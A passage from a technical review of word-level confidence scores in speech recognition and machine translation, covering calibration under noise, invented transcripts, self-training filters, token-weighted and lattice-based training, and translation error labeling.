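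Recalibration corrects the confidence scores but doesn't help find more errors. Unlike a single correction curve, selective scaling could in principle improve the ranking of the scores, but only if its classifier separated wrong tokens from right ones much better than the original scores do.

The correction also depends on the noise it was trained for, as results by noise level show.

| Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Wrong tokens above 0.7, before | Wrong tokens above 0.7, after |
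|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 4.12% | 3.35% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 | 3.61% | 4.60% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 | 3.81% | 7.55% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 | 5.73% | 5.17% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 | 11.15% | 6.11% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 | 23.96% | 13.49% | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Huo and colleagues trained the correction only on severe noise, below −5 decibels. It doubled the calibration error between −5 and 0 decibels, where the original probabilities were already well calibrated, probably by lowering scores that were about right.

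### Recognizers that invent text

Before measuring confidence, Huo and colleagues removed transcripts that looked invented. Such transcripts are a particular concern with recognizers built around a language model. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, a connector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the transcript, which can be a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), the recording contains no intelligible speech, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed it as "She asked if I had seen the movie", and another model transcribed it as a sentence about children talking by a door.

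Short interruptions can cause large errors. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted three or five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. Across seven recognizers, this raised the average word error rate from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversations, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% on read English. Averaged over languages, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversations with inserted noise. Human listeners had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, so the speech was mostly intelligible.

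Tay and colleagues also counted outputs that changed the speaker's meaning. For English utterances of fewer than six words, the rate was 20.5% to 38.5%, depending on the recognizer. For recordings they cut off mid-sentence, it was 6% to 12%. Some changes involved a single word, such as "no I can" becoming "no I can't".

Recognizers also tend to invent more content when the speech is less familiar. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 recognizers on recordings from courts, clinics, meetings and other settings, and had a language model judge which transcripts contained invented content. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the rate of invention and a measure of how much each collection differs from audiobooks. Word error rate is a poor guide to how often a recognizer invents content. One large Whisper model had similar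 error rates on US Supreme Court recordings (18.8%) and medical consultations (19.2%), but the judge found invention in 15.4% of the court transcripts and 4.5% of the medical ones.

These rates depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, ran two conventional recognizers, a CTC network and a transducer, on about 10,000 English utterances from the benchmark by Tay and colleagues. A simple rule flagged 185 outputs from the CTC network and 116 from the transducer, mostly because they shared no sequence of four words with the reference. A language model judge then checked the flagged outputs for fluent text that was substantially off topic, and confirmed only 1 from the CTC network and 8 from the transducer. In one confirmed case, the recognizer transcribed "birds that still look like a dinosaur" as "her that look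 like a diamond sword". From a sample of unflagged outputs, Sayed and colleagues estimate that the rule missed about 28 more from the transducer, which would bring its total to less than 0.4% of the utterances. The judge that Atwany and colleagues used agreed with a human annotator on 60% of difficult cases, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%.

One likely cause is that the language model stops using the recording. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier input contributes to the next token. The deeper layers gave considerable weight to the audio for ordinary words, but when the model invented words, nearly all the weight in every layer went to text.

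Yan and colleagues then built a recognizer with additional connections to the audio and tested it with three sizes of language model. Increasing the language model from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters lowered the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 6.6% to 4.7%, but raised their measure of invention from 8.7 to 12.8. The invention values are hard to interpret because they are higher than the reported number of inserted words would allow, but they rose steadily with model size. Atwany and colleagues had found less invention in larger Whisper models. The results may differ because larger Whisper models also have a larger audio-processing component, while Yan and colleagues enlarged only the language model.

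### Do confidence scores catch invented text?

Each token's probability depends on the earlier text, so once a recognizer has begun an invented phrase, the probabilities for the rest of it can be high. Token probabilities can still help detect inventions. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested them on telephone calls transcribed by Qwen2-Audio, a recognizer built on a language model. Flagging transcripts by their average token entropy found 83% of those labeled as invented, and 45% of the flags were correct. The labels came from a rule that combines word errors with differences in meaning, so some of the transcripts labeled as invented may contain severe mishearings instead.

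Waldendorf and colleagues also trained a detector on attention patterns, such as the share of attention that goes to the audio, using recordings of parliamentary speeches. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting invented transcripts from two recognizers. The detector shown is the version with 300 attention features.

| Recognizer and score | Parliamentary speeches | Telephone calls |
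|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, average entropy | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio, trained detector | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Voxtral, average entropy | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Voxtral, trained detector | 0.68 | 0.61 |

For Qwen2-Audio, the detector was better on familiar speech and worse on the calls, where it flagged 79% of the transcripts although only about 21% were bad. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute this mainly to a threshold that no longer fits, since the area under the precision-recall curve did not fall. But bad transcripts were about six times as common on the calls, so the area for random scores would have risen from about 0.03 to 0.2. An unchanged area therefore means the ranking got worse too, and a new threshold would not fully fix the detector. For Voxtral, the detector kept a small lead over entropy. Using only 99 features barely hurt performance on the speeches and raised the area on the calls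 to 0.64, which suggests that the versions with more features had learned details specific to parliamentary recordings.

Asking the model directly works poorly. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio whether it could transcribe noisy recordings reliably. It usually answered yes, even when its transcripts had many errors. Showing it one reliable and one unreliable example first helped only a little.

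The encoder's internal state predicted error rates much better than the average token probability did. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on this state to sort recordings into four levels of expected word error rate before the model produces any text. Its F1 score, averaged over the four levels, was 81% on familiar types of speech and noise and 78% on new ones. The average token probability, with thresholds fixed on the familiar data, scored 66% on both. The test on new types was fairly mild, since it used read speech with artificially mixed noise. Because the classifier judges the recording as a whole, a voice assistant could use it to decide when to ask the user to repeat a question, but not to identify which words would have been wrong.

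## Can word-level signals train a speech recognizer?

Word-level scores can help train a recognizer as well as flag doubtful words. In self-training, a recognizer learns from its own transcripts of recordings that no person has transcribed, and confidence scores help leave out the words that are probably wrong. When a human transcript exists, a program can use it instead of confidence to judge what is right. The program compares the recognizer's alternatives with the transcript and calculates how much each word helps or hurts.

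### Training on its own transcripts

*Unsupervised Training of a Speech Recognizer* (Kemp and Waibel, 1999) started with 30 minutes of transcribed German television news. A recognizer trained on this had a word error rate of 32%. It transcribed six more hours of news, and a second recognizer, trained on the words with high enough confidence, reached 24.2%. The second recognizer transcribed 32 hours, and a third, trained the same way on those transcripts, reached 21.4%. Adding another 21 hours brought no significant improvement. A recognizer trained on 15.5 hours of human transcripts reached 19.5%.

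A recognizer can learn from its own output because that output depends on a language model as well as the sound. In this system, the language model was trained on 102 million words of text. If a reporter on a bad telephone line says a name that the context makes obvious, the recognizer may get it right despite a poor acoustic match. Training on that word then adapts the acoustic model to speech on such a line.

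The confidence threshold determines how many of these useful words remain. The table shows results for four thresholds on the noisier parts of the news, where the initial recognizer had a word error rate of 38.75%.

| Confidence threshold | Word error rate | Hours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything kept) | 29.15% | 32 |
| 0.2 | 28.65% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 27.30% | 26 |
| 0.9 | 28.25% | 19 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.9, nearly all the remaining words are ones the recognizer already handles well, and in Kemp and Waibel's words "the system only learns what it already knows". At a threshold of 0, it also trains on all its mistakes. Training on everything still gained 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.45 at the best threshold, so most of the benefit did not depend on the final filter.

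Kemp and Waibel also simulated a perfect confidence measure by using human transcripts to remove every wrong word and no right ones. Training on 15.5 hours of speech gave a word error rate of 28.50% with their real measure, 27.35% with the perfect one, and 24.55% with the human transcripts themselves. In this experiment, better confidence scores could therefore lower the error rate by at most 1.15 points, while supplying the right words, which no confidence measure can do, lowered it by another 2.80.

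Wessel and Ney (2005), in *Unsupervised training of acoustic models for large vocabulary continuous speech recognition*, repeated the loop several times, starting from one transcribed hour of broadcast news and 72 untranscribed hours. The word error rate fell from 71.3% to 38.3% on one test and from 65.6% to 29.3% on another. These rates were still 14.3% and 18.6% higher, in relative terms, than those of a recognizer trained on human transcripts of all 72 hours.

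### When does filtering help?

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based selection on telephone calls as well as talks. The table shows the share of utterances with at least one error, overall and among the 200 with the highest confidence.

| Utterances | Talks | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.1% | 82.7% |
| Top 200 by the recognizer's own probabilities | 48.5% | 57.5% |
| Top 200 by a trained confidence model | 25.5% | 23.0% |
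| The same, using machine-made transcripts and a language model from the target domain | 18.5% | 17.0% |

Finding bad utterances was much easier. With every method, at least 93.5% of the 200 least trusted utterances contained an error, partly because most utterances overall contained one.

Li and colleagues did not train a recognizer on the selected utterances, so the table doesn't show whether the cleaner data would produce a better one. Error-free utterances are probably shorter and easier than average, which could limit their value, as happened with the 0.9 threshold on the German news.

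In one experiment, training on only the most confident transcripts worked less well than training on all of them. In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a "teacher" recognizer on 10.7 hours of transcribed company earnings calls and used it to transcribe another 18.9 hours. They then trained a "student", a recognizer that works in real time, on both sets. With only the human transcripts, the student had a word error rate of 7.19%. Adding the most confident quarter of the teacher's transcripts lowered it to 6.92%, adding half to 6.83%, and adding all of them to 6.63%. The teacher's word error rate on these recordings was 7.7%, so a filter had few errors to remove. They did not test a randomly chosen quarter, so the experiment does not show whether confidence selected better transcripts than chance.

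Police radio is much harder to transcribe. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two recognizers on their own transcripts of radio traffic from Baltimore and Chicago. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3-ASR, which initially got more than a third of the words wrong.

| Transcripts used for training | Baltimore: hours | Baltimore: word error rate | Chicago: hours | Chicago: word error rate |
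|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% | – | 34.4% |
| All | 23.7 | 36.0% | 23.9 | 31.5% |
| Average log probability of at least −1 | 23.6 | 35.6% | 23.9 | 31.5% |
| Accepted by a language model | 16.1 | 35.0% | 18.2 | 30.5% |
| At most 20% word errors, by human transcripts | 5.6 | 32.8% | 9.2 | 27.0% |

The filter based on the recognizer's own probabilities discarded almost nothing. Chaparala and colleagues took its threshold from Whisper's decoding rules, and a stricter one might have worked better. The language model used only each transcript and the city's name, without the recordings, to assess whether the text was plausible for police radio. In the last row, the recognizer improved most with the fewest hours, which shows how much a very good filter could add.

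Repeating the loop with the language model as judge lowered the word error rate by only about 1% in relative terms between the first and third rounds. The judge accepted more transcripts each round, but the accepted transcripts contained more errors. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that the recognizer may have learned to write more plausible text without becoming more accurate.

### Weighting each token

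Instead of keeping or discarding whole utterances, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Recognizer*, gave each token in a machine-made transcript its own weight. Their training loss is

L = −Σ Sₜ × log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, audio)

where yₜ is a token in the recognizer's own transcript and Sₜ is its quality score. A token with a score of 2 counts twice as much as one with a score of 1.

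The recognizer's own confidence is the obvious choice for Sₜ. But Hu and colleagues found that on noisy recordings, 60% of wrong tokens had high confidence and 52% of correct ones had low confidence, so a wrong token was more likely than a correct one to have high confidence. This seems to conflict with Whisper's respectable ROC areas in other tests. It may be because "high" means above 1, and in an example they give, each transcript's scores average exactly 1. If all transcripts are scaled this way, the percentages would compare tokens only with others in the same transcript and wouldn't reflect the lower scores that bad recordings tend to get overall.

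STAR uses attention instead. When Whisper wrote a correct token, much of its attention went to other words in the transcript, but when it wrote a wrong one, nearly all the attention went to a fixed instruction token at the start. An "attentive score" adds up the attention between a token and the rest of the transcript. This score separated correct tokens from wrong ones better than confidence did but varied more among correct tokens, so STAR combines the two and relies on the attentive score where they conflict. In one example, the recognizer wrote "scientific teams" for "scientific themes". The confidence of "teams" was 1.17, above the average for the sentence, while its STAR score was 0.41.

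The table gives word error rates for a large Whisper model on five of the 17 test sets.

| Recordings | No further training | Plain self-training | Weighted by confidence | STAR | Human transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real background noise | 6.8% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Babble of voices | 40.2% | 37.6% | 33.5% | 30.2% | 27.2% |
| Noisy radio | 46.9% | 47.2% | 45.5% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
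| TED talks | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Telephone calls | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 9.9% |

STAR beat plain self-training on all 17 sets and needed less than an hour of untranscribed speech. But Chaparala and colleagues got higher word error rates on police radio with STAR than with plain self-training on all the transcripts, for both recognizers and in both cities. In Baltimore, STAR made both recognizers worse than they were without it. A high initial error rate cannot fully explain these results, since Hu and colleagues got a small gain on radio recordings with even more errors.

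STAR's weights are always positive, so training still makes the mistaken word "teams" more likely in that recording, though its score of 0.41 reduces the effect. Without the correct transcript, the method has no basis for making a word less likely in favor of a better one.

### When confident mistakes grow

Test-time adaptation applies the same idea to a single recording. The recognizer adjusts its parameters to that recording, transcribes it, and then returns to its original state. Many of these methods minimize entropy, which makes the recognizer more certain of its output.

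Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, show how this can go wrong. They added noise to audiobook recordings and selected the 100 utterances on which the smallest Whisper model was most confident. Its word error rate on these was 83.6%, compared with 45% on the whole test set. An entropy-based method called SUTA raised the rate on these utterances to 122.4%; it can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Invented or repeated phrases may explain the pattern, since they can get high token probabilities.

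Fang and colleagues used a separate network, CLAP, to score how well each of several candidate transcripts matched the sound, then raised the probability of candidates that scored above average. This lowered the word error rate to 45.2% on the 100 confident utterances. Across eight kinds of noise, the average rate fell from 32.7% to 28.6%, compared with 32.3% for SUTA. CLAP's scores were more useful than the recognizer's own certainty, even though their rank correlation with the word error rate was only −0.43.

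Entropy minimization can still help on average. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a small Whisper model in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*. They had the model produce 16 transcripts of each recording and raised the probability of those with lower entropy than the others. They also minimized the entropy at each token, and showed that the correct gradient contains a term for each of these two steps. The average word error rate over ten kinds of noise fell from 22.5% to 20.8% with randomly sampled transcripts, and to 19.2% with the 16 best transcripts from a beam search.

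Part of the larger gain comes from beam search itself. On one kind of noise, the unadapted model's word error rate was 27.4% when it always output the most likely next token and 24.7% with beam search. The full method reached 23.2%. On Polish, beam search alone did better than the adapted model.

The two studies are consistent. Making the recognizer more certain removes stray errors on the many recordings where its most likely transcript is already mostly right, but it reinforces mistakes on recordings where the recognizer is confidently wrong. The average over a whole test set can therefore improve while those recordings get worse.

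### Credit from a known transcript

With a human transcript, training can push words down as well as up. In 2002, Povey and Woodland, in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, introduced a way to divide the credit among all the words in a lattice. Their method maximizes the expected accuracy

F = Σ P(W|X) × A(W), summed over all paths W

where A(W) is the number of correct words in a transcript minus the number of inserted ones.

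In the lattice with three paths, "the cat sat" has probability 0.4, and "a cat sad" and "a hat sat" have probability 0.3 each. If the speaker said "the cat sat", the paths have accuracies of 3, 1 and 1, so the average accuracy F is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8.

Training needs to know how F changes when the score of one link changes. Raising the log score of link e by a small amount δ multiplies the score of every path through e by about 1 + δ. Those paths hold a share p(e) of the total probability, the link's posterior, and have an average accuracy of A(e). F is a ratio, with the sum of each path's score times its accuracy on top and the sum of the scores below. Relative to the original sum of scores, the top rises by δ × p(e) × A(e) and the bottom by δ × p(e). The rate of change is therefore

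∂F / ∂ log w(e) = p(e) × (A(e) − F)

| Link | Posterior p(e) | Average accuracy A(e) | A(e) − 1.8 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 3 | +1.2 | +0.48 |
| a | 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.48 |
| cat (after "the") | 0.4 | 3 | +1.2 | +0.48 |
| cat (after "a") | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.24 |
| hat | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.24 |
| sat (after "the cat") | 0.4 | 3 | +1.2 | +0.48 |
| sad | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.24 |
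| sat (after "a hat") | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.24 |

The credits at each position add up to zero, so training shifts probability from some links to others. A correct word can get negative credit. "Sat" after "a hat" is correct, but its path has two errors, and raising the word's score would make that path more probable.

In reinforcement learning, the difference A(e) − F is called an advantage, which is how much better the expected result is after a given choice than on average. The forward-backward sums give it exactly for all the paths in the lattice, without sampling. It matches the usual definition for the first word. For later words, the usual definition compares a choice only with other ways of continuing the same text, so "cat" after "the" would have an advantage of zero because the lattice has no alternative there.

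With a threshold of 0.5, self-training on this lattice would keep "cat" and "sat" from the most probable transcript, each with a posterior of 0.7, and discard "the" at 0.4. The reference-based method instead gives "the" a larger net credit than either of them. "Cat" gets +0.48 after "the" and −0.24 after "a", for a net credit of +0.24, and the same is true of "sat". The human transcript determines whether a word's credit is positive or negative, although the posterior affects its size. If the speaker had said "a hat sat", all the posteriors would be the same, but the credit would be −0.24 for "the" and +0.24 for "a".

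Counting errors exactly would require aligning every path with the reference, so Povey and Woodland approximated each word's accuracy from its timing. If a word covers a fraction o of a reference word's duration, it scores −1 + 2o when the words match and −1 + o when they differ. Full overlap gives 1 for a correct word and 0 for a substitution, and no overlap gives −1, the value of an insertion. Another forward-backward pass produces A(e) for every link. Povey and Woodland applied the method to words and to phones, the individual speech sounds, and slightly preferred phones.

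Minimum phone error training with 265 hours of speech lowered the word error rate on telephone conversations from 45.6% to 40.8%. An earlier method, which raises the probability of the whole correct sentence, reached 41.8%, or 41.4% with smoothing. With 68 hours of speech, word-level training had a lower error rate than phone-level training on the training data (25.9% against 27.9%) but a slightly higher one on the test data (43.3% against 43.1%).

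Without smoothing, phone-level training on the 68 hours overfit, even with correct credit assignment. It lowered the error rate on the training lattices from 41.8% to 28.5% but raised the test error rate from 46.6% to 50.7%. I-smoothing addresses this by mixing in a fixed amount of ordinary training on the correct transcript for each component of the acoustic model, so components with little data stay closer to their original values.

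### From lattices to samples

For recognizers without a lattice, Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, minimize the expected number of word errors over a handful of transcripts. If the recognizer samples N transcripts yᵢ, the gradient of the expected errors is approximately

(1/N) × Σ (E(yᵢ) − Ē) × ∇ log P(yᵢ|X)

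where E(yᵢ) is the number of word errors in a transcript and Ē is the average over the samples. Training moves in the opposite direction, so transcripts with fewer errors than average become more probable.

The log probability of a transcript is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a score for the whole transcript weights every token equally in training. If the recognizer samples "a hat sat", the correct "sat" gets the same penalty as "a" and "hat". Over many samples, the credit for each word approaches the lattice value. "A" appears in 60% of the samples, and their accuracy averages 0.8 below the overall mean, which again gives −0.48. With only a few samples, the estimate for each word is very noisy.

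Sampling worked poorly in Prabhavalkar and colleagues' tests on voice searches. It cut the expected number of errors by about half, but the transcripts that beam search chose got worse. They suspect that sampling trains the recognizer on improbable transcripts that beam search never considers. Using the N-best list instead, with each transcript weighted by its probability, lowered the word error rate from 8.1% to 7.5% for one recognizer and from 7.2% to 6.9% for another. A list of four transcripts was enough. As with I-smoothing, training needed a small share of the ordinary loss on the correct transcript to remain stable.

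These gains are smaller than those in older recognizers. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) suggests this may be because the older systems had first learned from separate frames, while newer ones have already trained on whole sequences.

Recognizers built on language models now use a close relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores a group of sampled transcripts, and each transcript's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) takes the rewards directly from human transcripts, which avoids training a separate reward model that the recognizer could learn to exploit. The advantage still applies to the whole transcript, so every token gets the same value.

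The results depend on the choice of recordings and rewards. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, first used randomly chosen recordings and rewarded accuracy alone. The word error rate fell slightly on short recordings, from 10.25% to 10.17%, but rose on long ones, from 6.35% to 6.63%. They then added long recordings, recordings with names and other keywords, and recordings for which different recognizers produced conflicting or repetitive transcripts. They also introduced a penalty for invented text and a reward for keywords. Together, these changes lowered the error rate to 9.71% on short recordings and 6.03% on long ones.

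If all the transcripts sampled for a recording get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the recognizer learns nothing from that recording. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore measures each recording's "headroom", the difference in character error rate between a typical transcript and the best one in the group. A recording that the recognizer transcribes the same way every time has no headroom, although a confidence filter for self-training would probably rank it near the top.

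## What happened when machine translation borrowed word confidence?

A recording has one correct transcript, but a French sentence can have many good English translations. Researchers who brought word confidence into machine translation in the early 2000s therefore had to decide when two candidate translations contain the same word, and which words to call wrong.

### Predicting one translator's next words

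*Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction* (Gandrabur and Foster, 2003), the first attempt, avoided both problems. It dealt with a program that suggests the next one to four words while a translator types. A suggestion counted as correct only if it matched what that translator wrote, so there was one right answer, as in speech recognition.

The confidence model was a small neural network like those used in speech recognition. Its inputs included the translation model's own probability for the suggestion, the best suggestion's share of the total probability of the top five, and the number of alternatives in the search. For a weak translation model, whose suggestions were right 9% of the time, the network raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.80 to 0.87. For a stronger one, right 22% of the time, it raised the area only from 0.860 to 0.864.

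The network still made the stronger model more useful. In a simulation of a translator who accepts every correct suggestion, it raised the typing time saved from 17.4% to 19.3%. The program weighs the time a suggestion might save against the time lost reading a wrong one, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. When the program chose between the two models' suggestions using the models' own probabilities, it was right 17.5% of the time, less often than the stronger model alone. Using the network's confidence instead raised this to 23.9%, because the network had put both models' scores on a common scale.

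### Matching words without a clock

In a speech lattice, two words compete if they cover the same stretch of sound. Candidate translations have no shared time axis, and they differ in length and word order, so the same word can appear in different places. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) compares several rules for deciding whether another candidate supports a word. Under each rule, the word's posterior is the supporting candidates' share of the total probability.

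Suppose the output is "we can do that now", with a probability of 0.40, and the other candidates are "now we can do that" (0.35) and "we could do that now" (0.25). The rules give "can" and "now" these posteriors:

| The other candidate has the word | "can" | "now" |
|---|---|---|
| In the same position | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Within three positions | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| At the place aligned with it | 0.75 | 0.65 |
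| Anywhere in the sentence | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The first rule is too strict, because one extra word at the start shifts all the others out of position. The third aligns the two sentences the way scoring programs align transcripts. It matches "can" but treats the moved "now" as one deletion and one insertion. The last rule ignores order and counts occurrences, so a second "the" in a sentence gets its own probability.

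The two position rules work on a word graph with the forward-backward algorithm. The other two need an N-best list, because a graph stores only local information, not how often a word occurs on a whole path. Ueffing and Ney used lists of 10,000 to 15,000 candidates, long enough that the window of three positions worked almost as well as on the graph.

They also tested a score that needs no alternative translations. To compute it, they look up every phrase of the source sentence in a bilingual phrase table and add up the scores of the entries whose translation contains the word. The results table shows confidence error rates, in percent, on printer manuals translated from French, parliamentary speeches from Spanish and news from Chinese, all into English.

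| Score | Manuals | Speeches | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word tagged as the majority class | 42.2 | 30.2 | 46.2 |
| Same position | 39.7 | – | – |
| Within three positions | 31.6 | 26.7 | 39.2 |
| Aligned place | 31.3 | 25.7 | 37.2 |
| Anywhere, by count | 31.9 | 27.6 | 37.0 |
| Phrase table | 30.6 | 26.8 | 37.3 |

The alignment rule cut tagging errors by 15% to 26% from the baseline, compared with 19% to 35% for the speech posteriors of Wessel and colleagues. So posteriors carried over fairly well to translation once the rule allowed words to change position.

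The phrase table was best on the manuals, which have a narrow vocabulary, but on the speeches its ROC area was only 0.675, against 0.754 for the alignment rule. Its best result was on Spanish manuals translated by Systran, a commercial system that wasn't built from statistics. There, the phrase table cut the confidence error rate from 43.7% to 17.3%. Systran lacked the manuals' terminology, which the phrase table contained, so many of the errors were probably easy to find.

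### Which word is wrong?

All these figures depend on labels, and Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, had already noted that correctness is not intuitively clear in translation and proposed several definitions. An example from Raybaud, Langlois and Smaïli (2011), in *“This sentence is wrong.” Detecting errors in machine-translated sentences*, shows why one definition is not enough. The French sentence "Ces mots sont presque synonymes" can be translated as "These words are almost synonyms" or "These words have close meanings". A program that outputs "These words have close synonyms" has made a mistake, but which words count as wrong depends on which translation is used as the reference.

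| Reference | These | words | have | close | synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These words are almost synonyms" | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| "These words have close meanings" | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Either of the two | right | right | right | right | right |

Accepting a word that matches either reference is meant to avoid marking correct words as errors, but here it leaves a real error unmarked. The error is the combination of "close" with "synonyms", and changing either part of the sentence would fix it.

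Ueffing and Ney measured the effect on the parliamentary speeches, which had two reference translations. They counted 69.8% of the output words as correct when each word had to align with the same word in the nearer reference, and 81.5% when it only had to occur somewhere in either reference. The lenient rule therefore removes nearly four in ten of the errors counted under the strict rule, with no change in the translation.

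Which confidence score did better also depended on the labels. With the nearer reference, the alignment rule had the larger ROC area when labels depended on word order (0.754 against 0.714 for the count rule), but the count rule did when labels ignored order (0.783 against 0.742). Each score did best on the kind of label it resembled, so part of its success came from predicting the labeling rule.

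Human labels don't depend on a reference translation, but they are slow to produce. Raybaud, Langlois and Smaïli (2009), in *Efficient Combination of Confidence Measures for Machine Translation*, estimated that labeling a thousand words takes about two hours and that training needs hundreds of thousands of labeled words. They also noted that the result depends very much on who does the labeling.

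Their solution was to damage good translations automatically. A program turned "need to adapt to these goals" into "must to adapt to these goal", for example, so it knew where the errors were. Their classifier used five features of each word:

- its probability given the preceding words
- its probability given the following words
- how strongly it is associated with the other words of the translation
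- how strongly it is associated with the words of the source sentence
- whether it is a function word such as "the"

On the artificial errors, the classifier accepted every correct word and caught 73% of the wrong ones. Real translations were much harder. In the 2011 study, Raybaud and colleagues trained a network with 66 features on artificial errors and tested it on 150 machine-translated sentences they had labeled by hand. The equal error rate was 35.0%. At that rate, a 1,000-word text with 16% of its words wrong, which they considered typical, would get about 104 correct flags and 294 false ones.

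The artificial data was still useful for training. A network trained instead on 70 hand-labeled sentences did slightly worse, with an equal error rate of 36.8%, although its test set had only 50 sentences. The near-perfect result from 2009 probably came from testing on errors made by the same program that made the training errors.

Five volunteers then corrected translations with and without highlighted words. They took 87 seconds per sentence with highlighting and 77 without, and the quality of their corrections was about the same. The test was too small to be conclusive. The volunteers found the false alarms disconcerting, much as transcript editors did when they worked with speech confidence scores.

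### From words to error spans

After translation models had become neural networks, Lu, Zeng and colleagues still called confidence estimation a "severe challenge" in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022). By then, much of the research had moved to quality estimation, which judges a translation from the source text and the output, regardless of which system produced it. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs competitions in which programs mark the spans of text that contain errors and label each error minor or major.

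*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 competition, which covered 16 language pairs and texts from news, fiction, social media and speech. Human annotators marked errors directly in the output, so a correct but unusual wording no longer counted as wrong just because a reference lacked it. References can also be poor. For English to Russian, human judges ranked the professional reference translation between ninth and eleventh out of 19 entries.

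The competition scores spans by F1 over marked characters. In one of the organizers' examples, a program translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" Suppose an annotator marks only "Spanish" and a detector marks "speak Spanish". The detector covers all 7 characters of the error but marks 13, so precision is 0.54, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.70. If the detector gets the severity wrong, it receives half credit for the matching characters.

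Every entrant in the span task used a large language model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned to list each error with its severity and category. Lavie and colleagues found that the detectors still performed well below human annotators, had trouble balancing precision and recall, and varied greatly in performance between language pairs.

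The errors differ between languages. In translations into Maasai, annotators often marked the whole passage, frequently because the program had invented text. In translations from Czech to German, they mostly marked short, isolated spans. A detector that marks too much would therefore score only slightly worse on Maasai but much worse on German.

Human annotators also disagree. For most language pairs, two people annotated each translation. Their overall error rates were close, at 33.6% and 32.5%, but they may have marked different words. A test on whole passages gives a better idea of how far they agreed. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first annotator scored it below 10 out of 100, and measured how well other scores identified these translations. The table shows F1 at the best threshold for each score. The control is a program that receives only the source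 text.

| From English into | Second annotator | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 15% | 13% |

In the first three rows, many translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, and people agreed on these failures much better than the programs did. Claude 4's 77% on Arabic is barely above the 76% reached by the control, which did not read the translations. In Russian, the second annotator did no better than the control, so the first annotator's labels are a weak standard for judging any detector of the worst translations.

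### Quality scores as rewards

Word scores can also improve the translations themselves. Ueffing and Ney multiplied the confidences of all the words in each candidate and used the product as an extra score for choosing from the N-best list. On the parliamentary speeches, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 45.5 to 46.5. When three other extra scores were already in use, it raised BLEU by 0.6.

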